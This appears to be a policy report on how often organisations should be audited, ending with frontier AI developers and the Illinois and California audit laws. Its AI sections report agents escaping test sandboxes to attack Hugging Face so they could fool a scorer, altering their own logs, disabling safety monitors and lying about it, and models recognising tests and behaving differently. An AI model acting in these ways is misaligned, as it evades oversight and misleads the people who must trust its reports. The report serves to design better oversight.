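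An expiry date is hard to enforce when the public depends on the organisation. During the pandemic, IAF let certifiers postpone audits beyond the normal limits. In 2023 the EU extended the life of many older device certificates, because certifiers could not process the applications in time and hospitals risked losing devices they needed. The December 2025 proposal would remove the general five-year limit. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the proposal notes that certifiers could still set a limit where they had good grounds, and that periodic reviews would continue.

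Certifiers also used to differ in how much they re-examined at renewal, from a brief look at selected documents to something close to the original assessment. Under the rules of May 2026, they should concentrate on changes, surveillance results, past breaches and experience with the device in use, rather than repeat the original assessment. This saves effort if that assessment was right. If it wrongly passed the device, the renewal repeats the mistake unless the device has since caused visible problems.

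### Rotating auditors and paying them

An auditor who knows a company well works faster but may stop questioning familiar arrangements. European Union rules generally bar a lead auditor from leading or attending audits of the same device manufacturer for more than three years running. They also bar a certifier's staff from assessing a former employer or consultancy client for three years. In the United States, the partners in charge of a company's financial audit must rotate after five years. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an audit organisation can audit the same platform for at most ten years.

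Rotation does not remove the auditor's dependence on the client, as Gujarat's false pollution readings under a three-year limit showed. Device manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Under the 2026 rules, certifiers must quote the typical cost of surveillance and unannounced audits in advance and warn of any increase above 10%. They must also publish how long their assessments take and how closely their bills match their quotes. The European Commission wants manufacturers to be able to compare certifiers, and small companies will surely benefit. But the comparison covers only price and speed, so a certifier that finds more faults would look slower and more expensive, and the figures would not show that it was better. The legal minimum number of visits at least stops certifiers from competing by offering fewer.

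Under the PCAOB's arrangement, no single accounting firm can reward a lenient inspection, because firms cannot choose their inspectors and a general levy on listed companies and brokers funds the work. American nuclear operators pay fees to their regulator but cannot choose a different one.

The American process-safety standard requires the least separation between auditors and the people they audit. At least one person who knows the process must take part in the audit, but nobody from outside the plant has to. A review carried out only by the manager who runs the process is hardly an audit.

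### Inspectors who never leave

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They walk round the plant, attend meetings and watch tests. Operators must give them the same access as plant staff and may not warn colleagues of an inspector's arrival. The regulator moves inspectors to another site after some years to limit familiarity.

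A resident inspector sees ordinary operations, which makes it much harder for an operator to look safe only during inspections. Specialist teams also visit, and every quarter operators report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. If these figures or the inspectors' findings cross set thresholds, the regulator adds inspections, so continuous monitoring can trigger a review before an accident happens.

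Inspectors based permanently at a site can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They knew of some signs, including air filters that kept clogging with rust, but the regulator did not connect them. The audit interval was already effectively zero, so shortening it could not have helped. Finding the corrosion required someone to look under the acid deposits on the lid.

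### What frequent audits cost

An unannounced audit of a small European device maker takes one auditor a day and costs about €12,000, including travel. At a large company, it takes two auditors two days and costs about €49,000. Auditing each of some 20,500 certificate holders this way once every five years would cost roughly €126 million a year. Officials expect to save between 30% and 70% of this if certifiers make unannounced visits only when they have a specific reason. These estimates have a wide range and leave out the time that company staff spend with the auditors.

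That time can matter as much as the fee, and it was what the Danish doctors complained about with announced surveys. A surprise visit spares an organisation the preparation, but it still causes disruption when many managers are away and auditors need their files.

Inspectors are often the scarcest resource. The law requires authorities to test the emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier Seveso sites at least every three years, but in 2022 tests were overdue for 21% of these plans. Countries mostly blamed the pandemic, but some told the European Commission that they lacked staff or money. Shortening the legal interval without adding inspectors may just lead to more overdue visits, or shorter ones.

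Frequent brief audits can leave faults in place longer than a thorough yearly audit if they miss many more of them. Suppose a regulator can fund either one thorough audit a year, which finds 90% of existing faults, or four brief ones. Under the earlier formula for imperfect audits, a fault lasts 7.3 months on average with the yearly audit. With four brief audits, the average is 4.5 months if each finds half the faults, but 8.5 months if each finds only 30%. Each brief audit has to find at least 34% of faults for the frequent schedule to be worthwhile. This assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding a fault, which is optimistic when auditors use the same checklist every quarter.

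Auditors who are short of time naturally turn to checklists. According to guidance attached to the American process-safety standard, a checklist suits a stable process but "may miss the most recent changes". The guidance is about hazard analysis, but the point applies equally to audits. The organisations that change fastest seem to need the most frequent audits, and a repeated checklist works worst for them.

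Frequent passes may also make customers and managers less watchful, though this is much harder to measure than the cost of the audits. An unbroken run of yearly certificates looks impressive even when every audit has missed the same fault, as happened at PIP.

### Common features and different intervals

Nearly all of these schemes require audits on a regular schedule, and most allow an earlier audit when there is reason to worry. Regulators or certifiers usually keep some power to restrict the organisation between full audits. The stricter schemes also combine light checks every year, a full reassessment every few years and constant monitoring where a failure would be catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for AI companies, with periodic deep assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

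The schemes agree far less on how often to audit. European inspectors normally visit an upper-tier chemical site every year, while an American employer may audit itself every three years. Under the square-root formula, an interval three times as long is cheapest only if an audit costs nine times as much relative to the expected harm. American chemical plants are very unlikely to be nine times safer than European ones, and self-audits should cost less than inspections. The difference more likely comes from how each government chose to regulate.

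The requirement that device makers have at least one surprise audit every five years looks equally hard to derive from risk. Suppose 5% of large manufacturers a year develop a fault that only such an audit would find. If each audit costs €49,000, five years would be the cheapest interval only if an undetected fault did about €78,000 of harm a year. A single defective implant could do more harm than that. Certifiers can audit more often, though, and the yearly audits will catch other faults.

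Regulators choose intervals of one, three or five years for many reasons, including budgets, past scandals and what the industry will accept. Because disasters are rare, an interval that is much too long can remain in use for decades. Auditors in most industries return within a few years, which is good evidence that regulators do not trust a pass indefinitely, but it does not prove that any of their intervals is right.

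## How long safety findings about frontier AI developers have stayed true

Inspectors have been visiting chemical plants and nursing homes for decades, but outside assessment of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, is only a few years old. Most of it has examined a single model shortly before release. A series of incidents in 2026 is evidence of how quickly a developer can change and how long it can take to notice that something has gone wrong. The incidents cannot show that full audits of a developer's safety practices fail, because there is no public record of a developer passing one beforehand.

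### What outsiders have examined

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the developers that belong to this industry body. Outside assessors may repeat a company's own tests to confirm the results, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. They assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The report does not cover broader auditing. Developers decide when assessments happen and how deep they go, so a developer could choose a convenient time and a narrow scope.

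Most outside assessments use only public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer grants private access, it usually does so under a one-off contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest of their four assurance levels. Such tests are still useful, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have found faults in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

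METR has come closest to assessing whole companies. In spring 2026 it published a test of how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

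The finding was not a pass, and METR did not expect it to stay accurate for long. METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the period it covered ended.

METR openly describes the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Companies could also remove private details. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. It takes no payment for this work, but it needs good relations with the companies to get access, and it acknowledges that this affected its choices. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure, which was probably stronger because the plants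 paid them.

### How quickly the models change

A finding about one model becomes less useful when the company replaces that model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5.5 followed in September, and other models came out in between. At this pace, a yearly auditor at Anthropic would find about seven new Opus models since the last visit. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by early October its staff were coding with agents based on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

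Release dates understate the change, because companies also train and test models they never release. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it began training several research models in May and June with no plan to release them. One of these was mainly responsible for an attack on another company in July. A test tied to public release would not have covered that model. METR could not have caught the behaviour in March either, because OpenAI had not yet begun the training in which it appeared.

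Developers' own ratings of how dangerous their models are have also changed within a year. OpenAI rated a model "High" for cyber capability in February 2026 and another "Critical" in September. The higher rating could reflect more capable models, harder tests or a stricter reading of the threshold. Whatever the reason, an outsider who judged in February that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate for a "High" model would have had to assess them again seven months later for a "Critical" one.

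### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates each new model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model will act harmfully in ways its developers did not intend. It publishes the rating in a system card, which describes the tests it ran on the model. The *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that Anthropic had rated an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In September, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 "low".

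That looks like an increase in risk within two months, but the two labels alone don't show whether the model, the method or the wording changed. Some earlier increases had not changed the "very low" label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, published in June, rates that model's risk "very low" but adds that it is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar caveat, that Opus 5's risk was higher than for models released before April's Mythos Preview. If risk had been rising while the label stayed the same, a small further rise could have been enough to change the label.

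The same word can also refer to different risks. In its May system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) described the catastrophic risks from releasing the model as "low" and the alignment risk as "very low". Comparing the first rating with a later alignment rating would not show whether either risk had changed. To find out whether Opus 5.5 is riskier than Opus 5, assessors would have to run the same tests on both and apply the same threshold.

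Some of these ratings also depend on comparison with an earlier model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique, points out that Anthropic produced no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 therefore inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile. This saves work and is reasonable if danger depends mainly on capability. But a less capable model can still behave worse, and a mistake about the first model carries over to every model compared with it. The CQC ran a similar risk when it carried forward old judgements on Wythenshawe Hospital under a newer date.

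### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026 several developers found that their agents had entered or interfered with outside computer systems, mostly during tests. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI and the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Who found or revealed it | Could a scheduled outside audit have seen it? |
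|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Possibly the warning signs; the attack only by luck |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not stated | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it | Only from records of the agents' internet use |
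| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Yes, by checking the test set-up |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Not stated | 18 September | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | Probably, by checking the test set-up |
| Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Not stated | 9 October | Anthropic disclosed it | Only from records of the model's actions |
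| OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 6 October for the second | 20 October | OpenAI disclosed it | Only by checking that the monitors were running |

The record is most complete for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, security staff began investigating an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders did not know how significant the other team's observations were. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found another way out, so an audit finding that the repair had worked would have stayed true for a few days at most.

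Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after the agents had also broken into OpenAI's network. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out.

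OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the break-in began, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. The longer delay is more useful for judging audits because it shows that people inside the company had information about the problem that did not reach those who needed it. An auditor who interviewed both teams in June might have connected what each team knew.

Two of the four explanations for the care home's failure could apply here. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on, which is deterioration. Its weak monitoring and poor communication between teams may already have existed in March. If so, an organisational audit that missed them then would have been a false pass.

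METR found in March that agents could plausibly start something without permission but could not make it robust. That finding held up better than a simple pass would have. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could halt the tests once it realised what was happening, which is roughly what one would expect from METR's finding. Even so, the finding did not prepare everyone for such an attack within four months. An investigator who later studied it titled her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

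Disclosure took much longer in most of the other cases. Australians learned about the Medicare incident 98 days after it happened, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip after 83 days, and Google made its disclosure about four months after the event.

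These delays probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody had noticed by November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found attempts to break into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, but did not report them until 28 September. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents.

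The public list is almost certainly incomplete. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may turn out to be trivial. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has shared information with the state.

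OpenAI was quicker to report problems in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two agents that switched off or removed monitoring during internal coding jobs. OpenAI reported the incidents about two weeks after they happened. This is only slightly encouraging, because the company was by then under intense scrutiny and had no outside victim to notify or negotiate with. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off.

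### What a visiting auditor could have caught

Suppose an auditor spends one week a year at OpenAI, on dates chosen at random. The chance that this week overlaps the three days of the Hugging Face attack is 9 in 365, or about 2.5%. The warning signs lasted 60 days, from 12 May, when the first agent left a message for others, to the eve of the attack, so the chance of overlapping them is 66 in 365, or 18%. With a week-long visit every quarter, the two chances would be about 10% and 73%. An auditor who was there at the right time might still notice nothing, since OpenAI's own staff were there throughout.

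Auditors can do better by reading records from the weeks they were away, as they do for a period finding. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Few auditors could read that many, and a sample would probably miss events this rare. If each break-in happened in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. A 50% chance would require about 29,000 runs.

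Anthropic's full review found three such incidents, and that count stood for about six weeks. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth. Either the review had missed it or the review had not covered the relevant runs.

Checking the test environment would have been far more efficient than reading the runs. The models could reach real organisations because someone had set up the tests wrongly, and an auditor could have found this by testing whether the environment was cut off from the internet. The auditor would also have needed to look beyond the developer. The start-up Irregular ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies' systems, and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week before. An audit that covered only the developer's own systems could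 have missed a fault that affected several companies at once. Insight Assurance's audit of METR had a similar limit, because it excluded Amazon's share of the controls.

Records help only if they are accurate. In July the agents put a great deal of effort into altering logs of their own actions because they expected an automated scorer to read them. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one of the agents that removed monitoring in October then told a member of staff that it had not. An auditor of an AI developer has to consider whether the systems under examination can edit the evidence, as well as whether staff have falsified records, as they might a medicine chart in a care home.

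Outsiders can still learn a lot when they know where to look. According to METR (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack. OpenAI gave them transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the models' written reasoning. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

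The report, however, concentrated on one week in July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. It is therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about whether the repairs worked.

### When a model recognises the test

Managers of American nursing homes adjust their staffing to the likely date of an inspection, so varying the date should reduce this. But an AI model can pick up clues from the test itself, such as an artificial task or a description of who is asking, so a surprise test with the same clues is no harder to recognise than one announced months ago.

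There is some evidence that models recognise tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that the model, released in February 2026, can often distinguish a test from real use even when its output doesn't mention this. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than its predecessor did. That counts as an improvement by one measure, but a model that mentions tests less may be just as aware of them. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this awareness was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention them less.

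Research by Transluce from August 2026 gives that prediction some support. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce's researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

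Even a modest problem can hide behind many clean tests if the model recognises most of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal no misbehaviour is then:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour expected in 1,000 tests | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
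| None | 10 cases | Less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 1 case | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 cases | 90% |

If the model recognises 99% of tests, a clean result is almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. Assessors would need 100 times as many tests to find the problem as with a model that recognised none, so making the tests harder to recognise is much better than repeating them.

A test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, because recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In July, OpenAI's agents knew that they were taking a test, and their efforts to score well caused much of the harm. Anthropic had given its models a fictional scenario, so they may have treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In another test during the summer, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software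 developer. Anthropic says it was very hard to dissuade the model, even after telling it that the people were real, though its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

Models can also influence the tools that measure them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another critique of Anthropic's work, cites the company's statement that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle interfere with its tests in this way. The statement is not evidence that Opus 4.6 did so, but if an assessor uses the same software for the next model, a second favourable result would not be fully independent of the first.

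Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what models do when nothing suggests they are being watched. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use are enough, because they do not let assessors anticipate new problems. His objection is fair, since a problem that shows up in ordinary use may already have harmed someone. But such samples could at least show whether a model that behaved well in tests behaves differently afterwards, much as the payroll records did for nursing homes.

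## How often frontier AI developers should be audited, and how

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a yearly outside audit of large frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028. Most other laws leave developers to assess themselves, and plans for more frequent checks are so far only proposals and pledges.

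### What the law requires

The Illinois requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of its models.

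The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. But each company sets its own danger thresholds, so one with lax thresholds could get a favourable report by keeping to them. The audit mainly tests whether a company does what it has promised, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that its models are safe.

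The company must give auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. It may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. The audit provisions do not mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company could reply that "materials" means documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

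The act requires a company to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no maximum number of months between audits, no period that each audit must cover and no deadline for the report. A company could perhaps hire its auditor in January one year and December the next, the same gap that the calendar-year rule for ISO surveillance audits allows. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

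Between audits, developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, proposed a public risk report at least every 90 days. The enacted law is weaker because its summaries are confidential and cover only internal use.

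Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most kinds of incident on the act's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified. It could have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the act exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour. Reporting an incident does not trigger an extra audit.

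California regulates the auditors instead. Its law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status for approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, but expressly does not require developers to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and they may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.

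On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the order brought forward the criteria for approved auditors to May 2027. It also told a state agency to advise him by 16 November 2026 on four ideas, including stationing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies and requiring reports when a developer loses control of a model. The order only asks for advice on these ideas, so it does not require any developer to let an auditor in.

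Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the earlier California and New York laws on frontier AI have no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement. Those laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The European Commission can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, but the AI Act sets no timetable for this.

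A voluntary European code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. They also bring in outside evaluators to test models, again with exceptions. The annual and six-month intervals apply to the company's own reviews, and the code does not require an outside audit of the whole company.

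### Bills and pledges

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress, so developers have no duties under it. If Congress passes a law on AI audits, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's own rules, provided the federal audits are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it sets no binding interval between audits, and a company could let three years pass between them without breaking any law.

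### Four levels of assurance

These laws and pledges give little detail on how deep an audit should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how long auditors stay, what they can see and what they could miss. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Would miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
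| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, plus some private information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sample logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several teams | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Faults outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
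| 3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

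At the first level, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and his co-authors warn that such conclusions have a "short half-life" and reveal little about the company as a whole. They want the first level to be the minimum for frontier AI, and the second to be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

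At the second level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in different teams, and compare the written policy with how people make decisions. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company has released. Before the Hugging Face attack, one team at OpenAI did not know how significant another team's observations were, and an audit at this level would have had a better chance of catching that failure. METR's exercise in spring 2026 had some features of this level, including private information about how staff used AI, but it covered only one month.

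Auditors at the third level follow training runs and releases as the company decides on them, and someone other than the company pays. The fourth level adds several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for staff who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels mostly describe how well an audit would withstand deception by the company. But a company's records can be wrong even if everyone there is honest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered the logs of what they had done. The proposal introduces logs with cryptographic proof of their origin at the third level and tamper-evident logs across the company's systems at the fourth. Developers of AI agents probably need some such protection much earlier, because auditors who sample altered logs at the second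 level could confidently reach a false conclusion.

The Illinois act does not specify a level. An auditor who studied internal controls, interviewed staff and reran tests could reach the second level, while one who only read documents on the company's premises might barely exceed the first. Both auditors could report that the company had substantially complied.

### Matching the interval to what changes

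Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review each aspect of a developer about as often as it changes, rather than everything at one interval, while also considering how much harm a change could do. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so they would get a deep review once or twice a year. Training runs, releases, later adjustments to a model and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour in use and the settings of the software around it.

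Each conclusion would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the model is released. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. The company would be expected to tell auditors about changes in advance, as European device manufacturers must tell their certifiers.

The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material enough to require a review. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm auditors, while reviewing only major releases could let a series of small updates add up to a large change that nobody examined. Automated monitoring is a useful check where the company judges its own changes, because it can reveal a change in behaviour after an update that seemed trivial.

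### A year with one audit in March

Suppose a developer releases a new model at the start of every second month, from February to December. Auditors visit every March and test the newest model, released in February. They also review the company's controls and find that it has substantially complied. By mid-December, the company has released five more models. If nobody else tests them, only one model in six gets an outside test while it is the newest.

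Some of the March findings could still be accurate in December. The written framework may not have changed, and the measures that protect unreleased models may still work. But suppose that four other findings, all true in March, have since become false:

| March finding | What changed | Time until the next March audit | What could reveal it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack alone | June's model can | 9 months, when auditors will test a later model | A review before June's release |
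| The company monitors all its internal AI agents | On 1 July a team switches monitoring off for some of them | 8 months | An automated daily check, or a random visit |
| Test environments are cut off from the internet | On 1 August someone opens a connection, and agents use it a month later | 7 months | An automated test before each run, or an incident review |
| The head of safety can stop a release | On 1 November that power passes to the head of product | 4 months | A review triggered by the change |

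A review before each release would catch June's increase in hacking ability if the auditors' tests could elicit it, but staff might have been using the model for weeks by then. A review triggered by the training run could start earlier, before the company gave the model to its staff.

Random visits would help with the monitoring. If auditors visited at a constant average rate of four times a year and checked the monitors properly each time, they would find the July fault after three months on average. The chance of a visit within the first month would be 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, compared with about 63% at twelve visits a year. If auditors had only an even chance of noticing the fault on each visit, the average wait at four visits a year would double to six months. An automated check could find the fault within a day, as long as the agents could not switch off that check too.

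Random visits at a rate of four a year would have had only a 28% chance of catching the internet connection in the month before the agents used it, so an automated test before each run would be far better. A review after the incident could establish what went wrong and whether the repair worked, but only once somebody had noticed the incident. At OpenAI, nobody noticed until more than a week after the agents had attacked another company.

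A governance review every six months would not have caught the November change any sooner. The extra review would have taken place in September, when the head of safety could still stop a release, and the next would have been the March audit, which was due anyway. It would be better for any change in who controls releases to trigger a review.

At the next March audit, auditors could still discover the earlier faults if they made a period finding, based on records from the whole year. If they described only the position in March, the team could switch its monitoring back on in February and pass. Illinois would improve its law considerably by requiring period findings, without adding any visits.

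If findings lapsed when their conditions stopped holding, the company's website would no longer present the whole March report as current in December. The finding about the newest model would lapse in April, when the next model was released, and the others would lapse once somebody detected or reported the changes. A customer could then see which findings still applied.

### Evaluators who stay

By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, six first-level reviews a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and a yearly second-level audit would add at least $1 million. The total is in the same range as their estimate for continuous third-level access. If each release review took three weeks, the six would also take 18 weeks a year, not counting the main audit. Narrower reviews would cost less, but with releases this frequent, having evaluators stay at the company starts to make sense.

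In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Both pledges are voluntary, though California asked for advice on the same idea six days after Amodei's announcement.

To judge those pledges fairly, outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, who pays them, whether they can see models before release, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. They also need to know whether the company can remove an evaluator who has found something embarrassing. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but can see only one team's records could easily learn less than a visiting auditor who can read everyone's.

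Embedded evaluators would be best placed to find problems that can be spotted only by connecting scattered information, such as the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. However, the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant also had daily access and missed years of corrosion. Evaluators with standing access could notice a fault sooner, but they still need time and a reason to look in the right place.

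### Whether yearly audits are too slow

Yearly audits are too slow for models, as the March example shows, but that objection is less convincing for the company's organisation. If a developer has no reliable way to pass warnings between teams, that weakness may well last for years, giving a thorough yearly audit several chances to find it. Defenders of the Illinois act can also point to the other reports developers must make during the year, though these would be better evidence if an outsider checked some of them before the next audit.

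In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's approach, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that AI changes so quickly that premature rules may entrench ineffective policies. This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into law, but a weaker one for delaying checks on simple facts, such as whether a monitor is running, because these should stay useful as models change.

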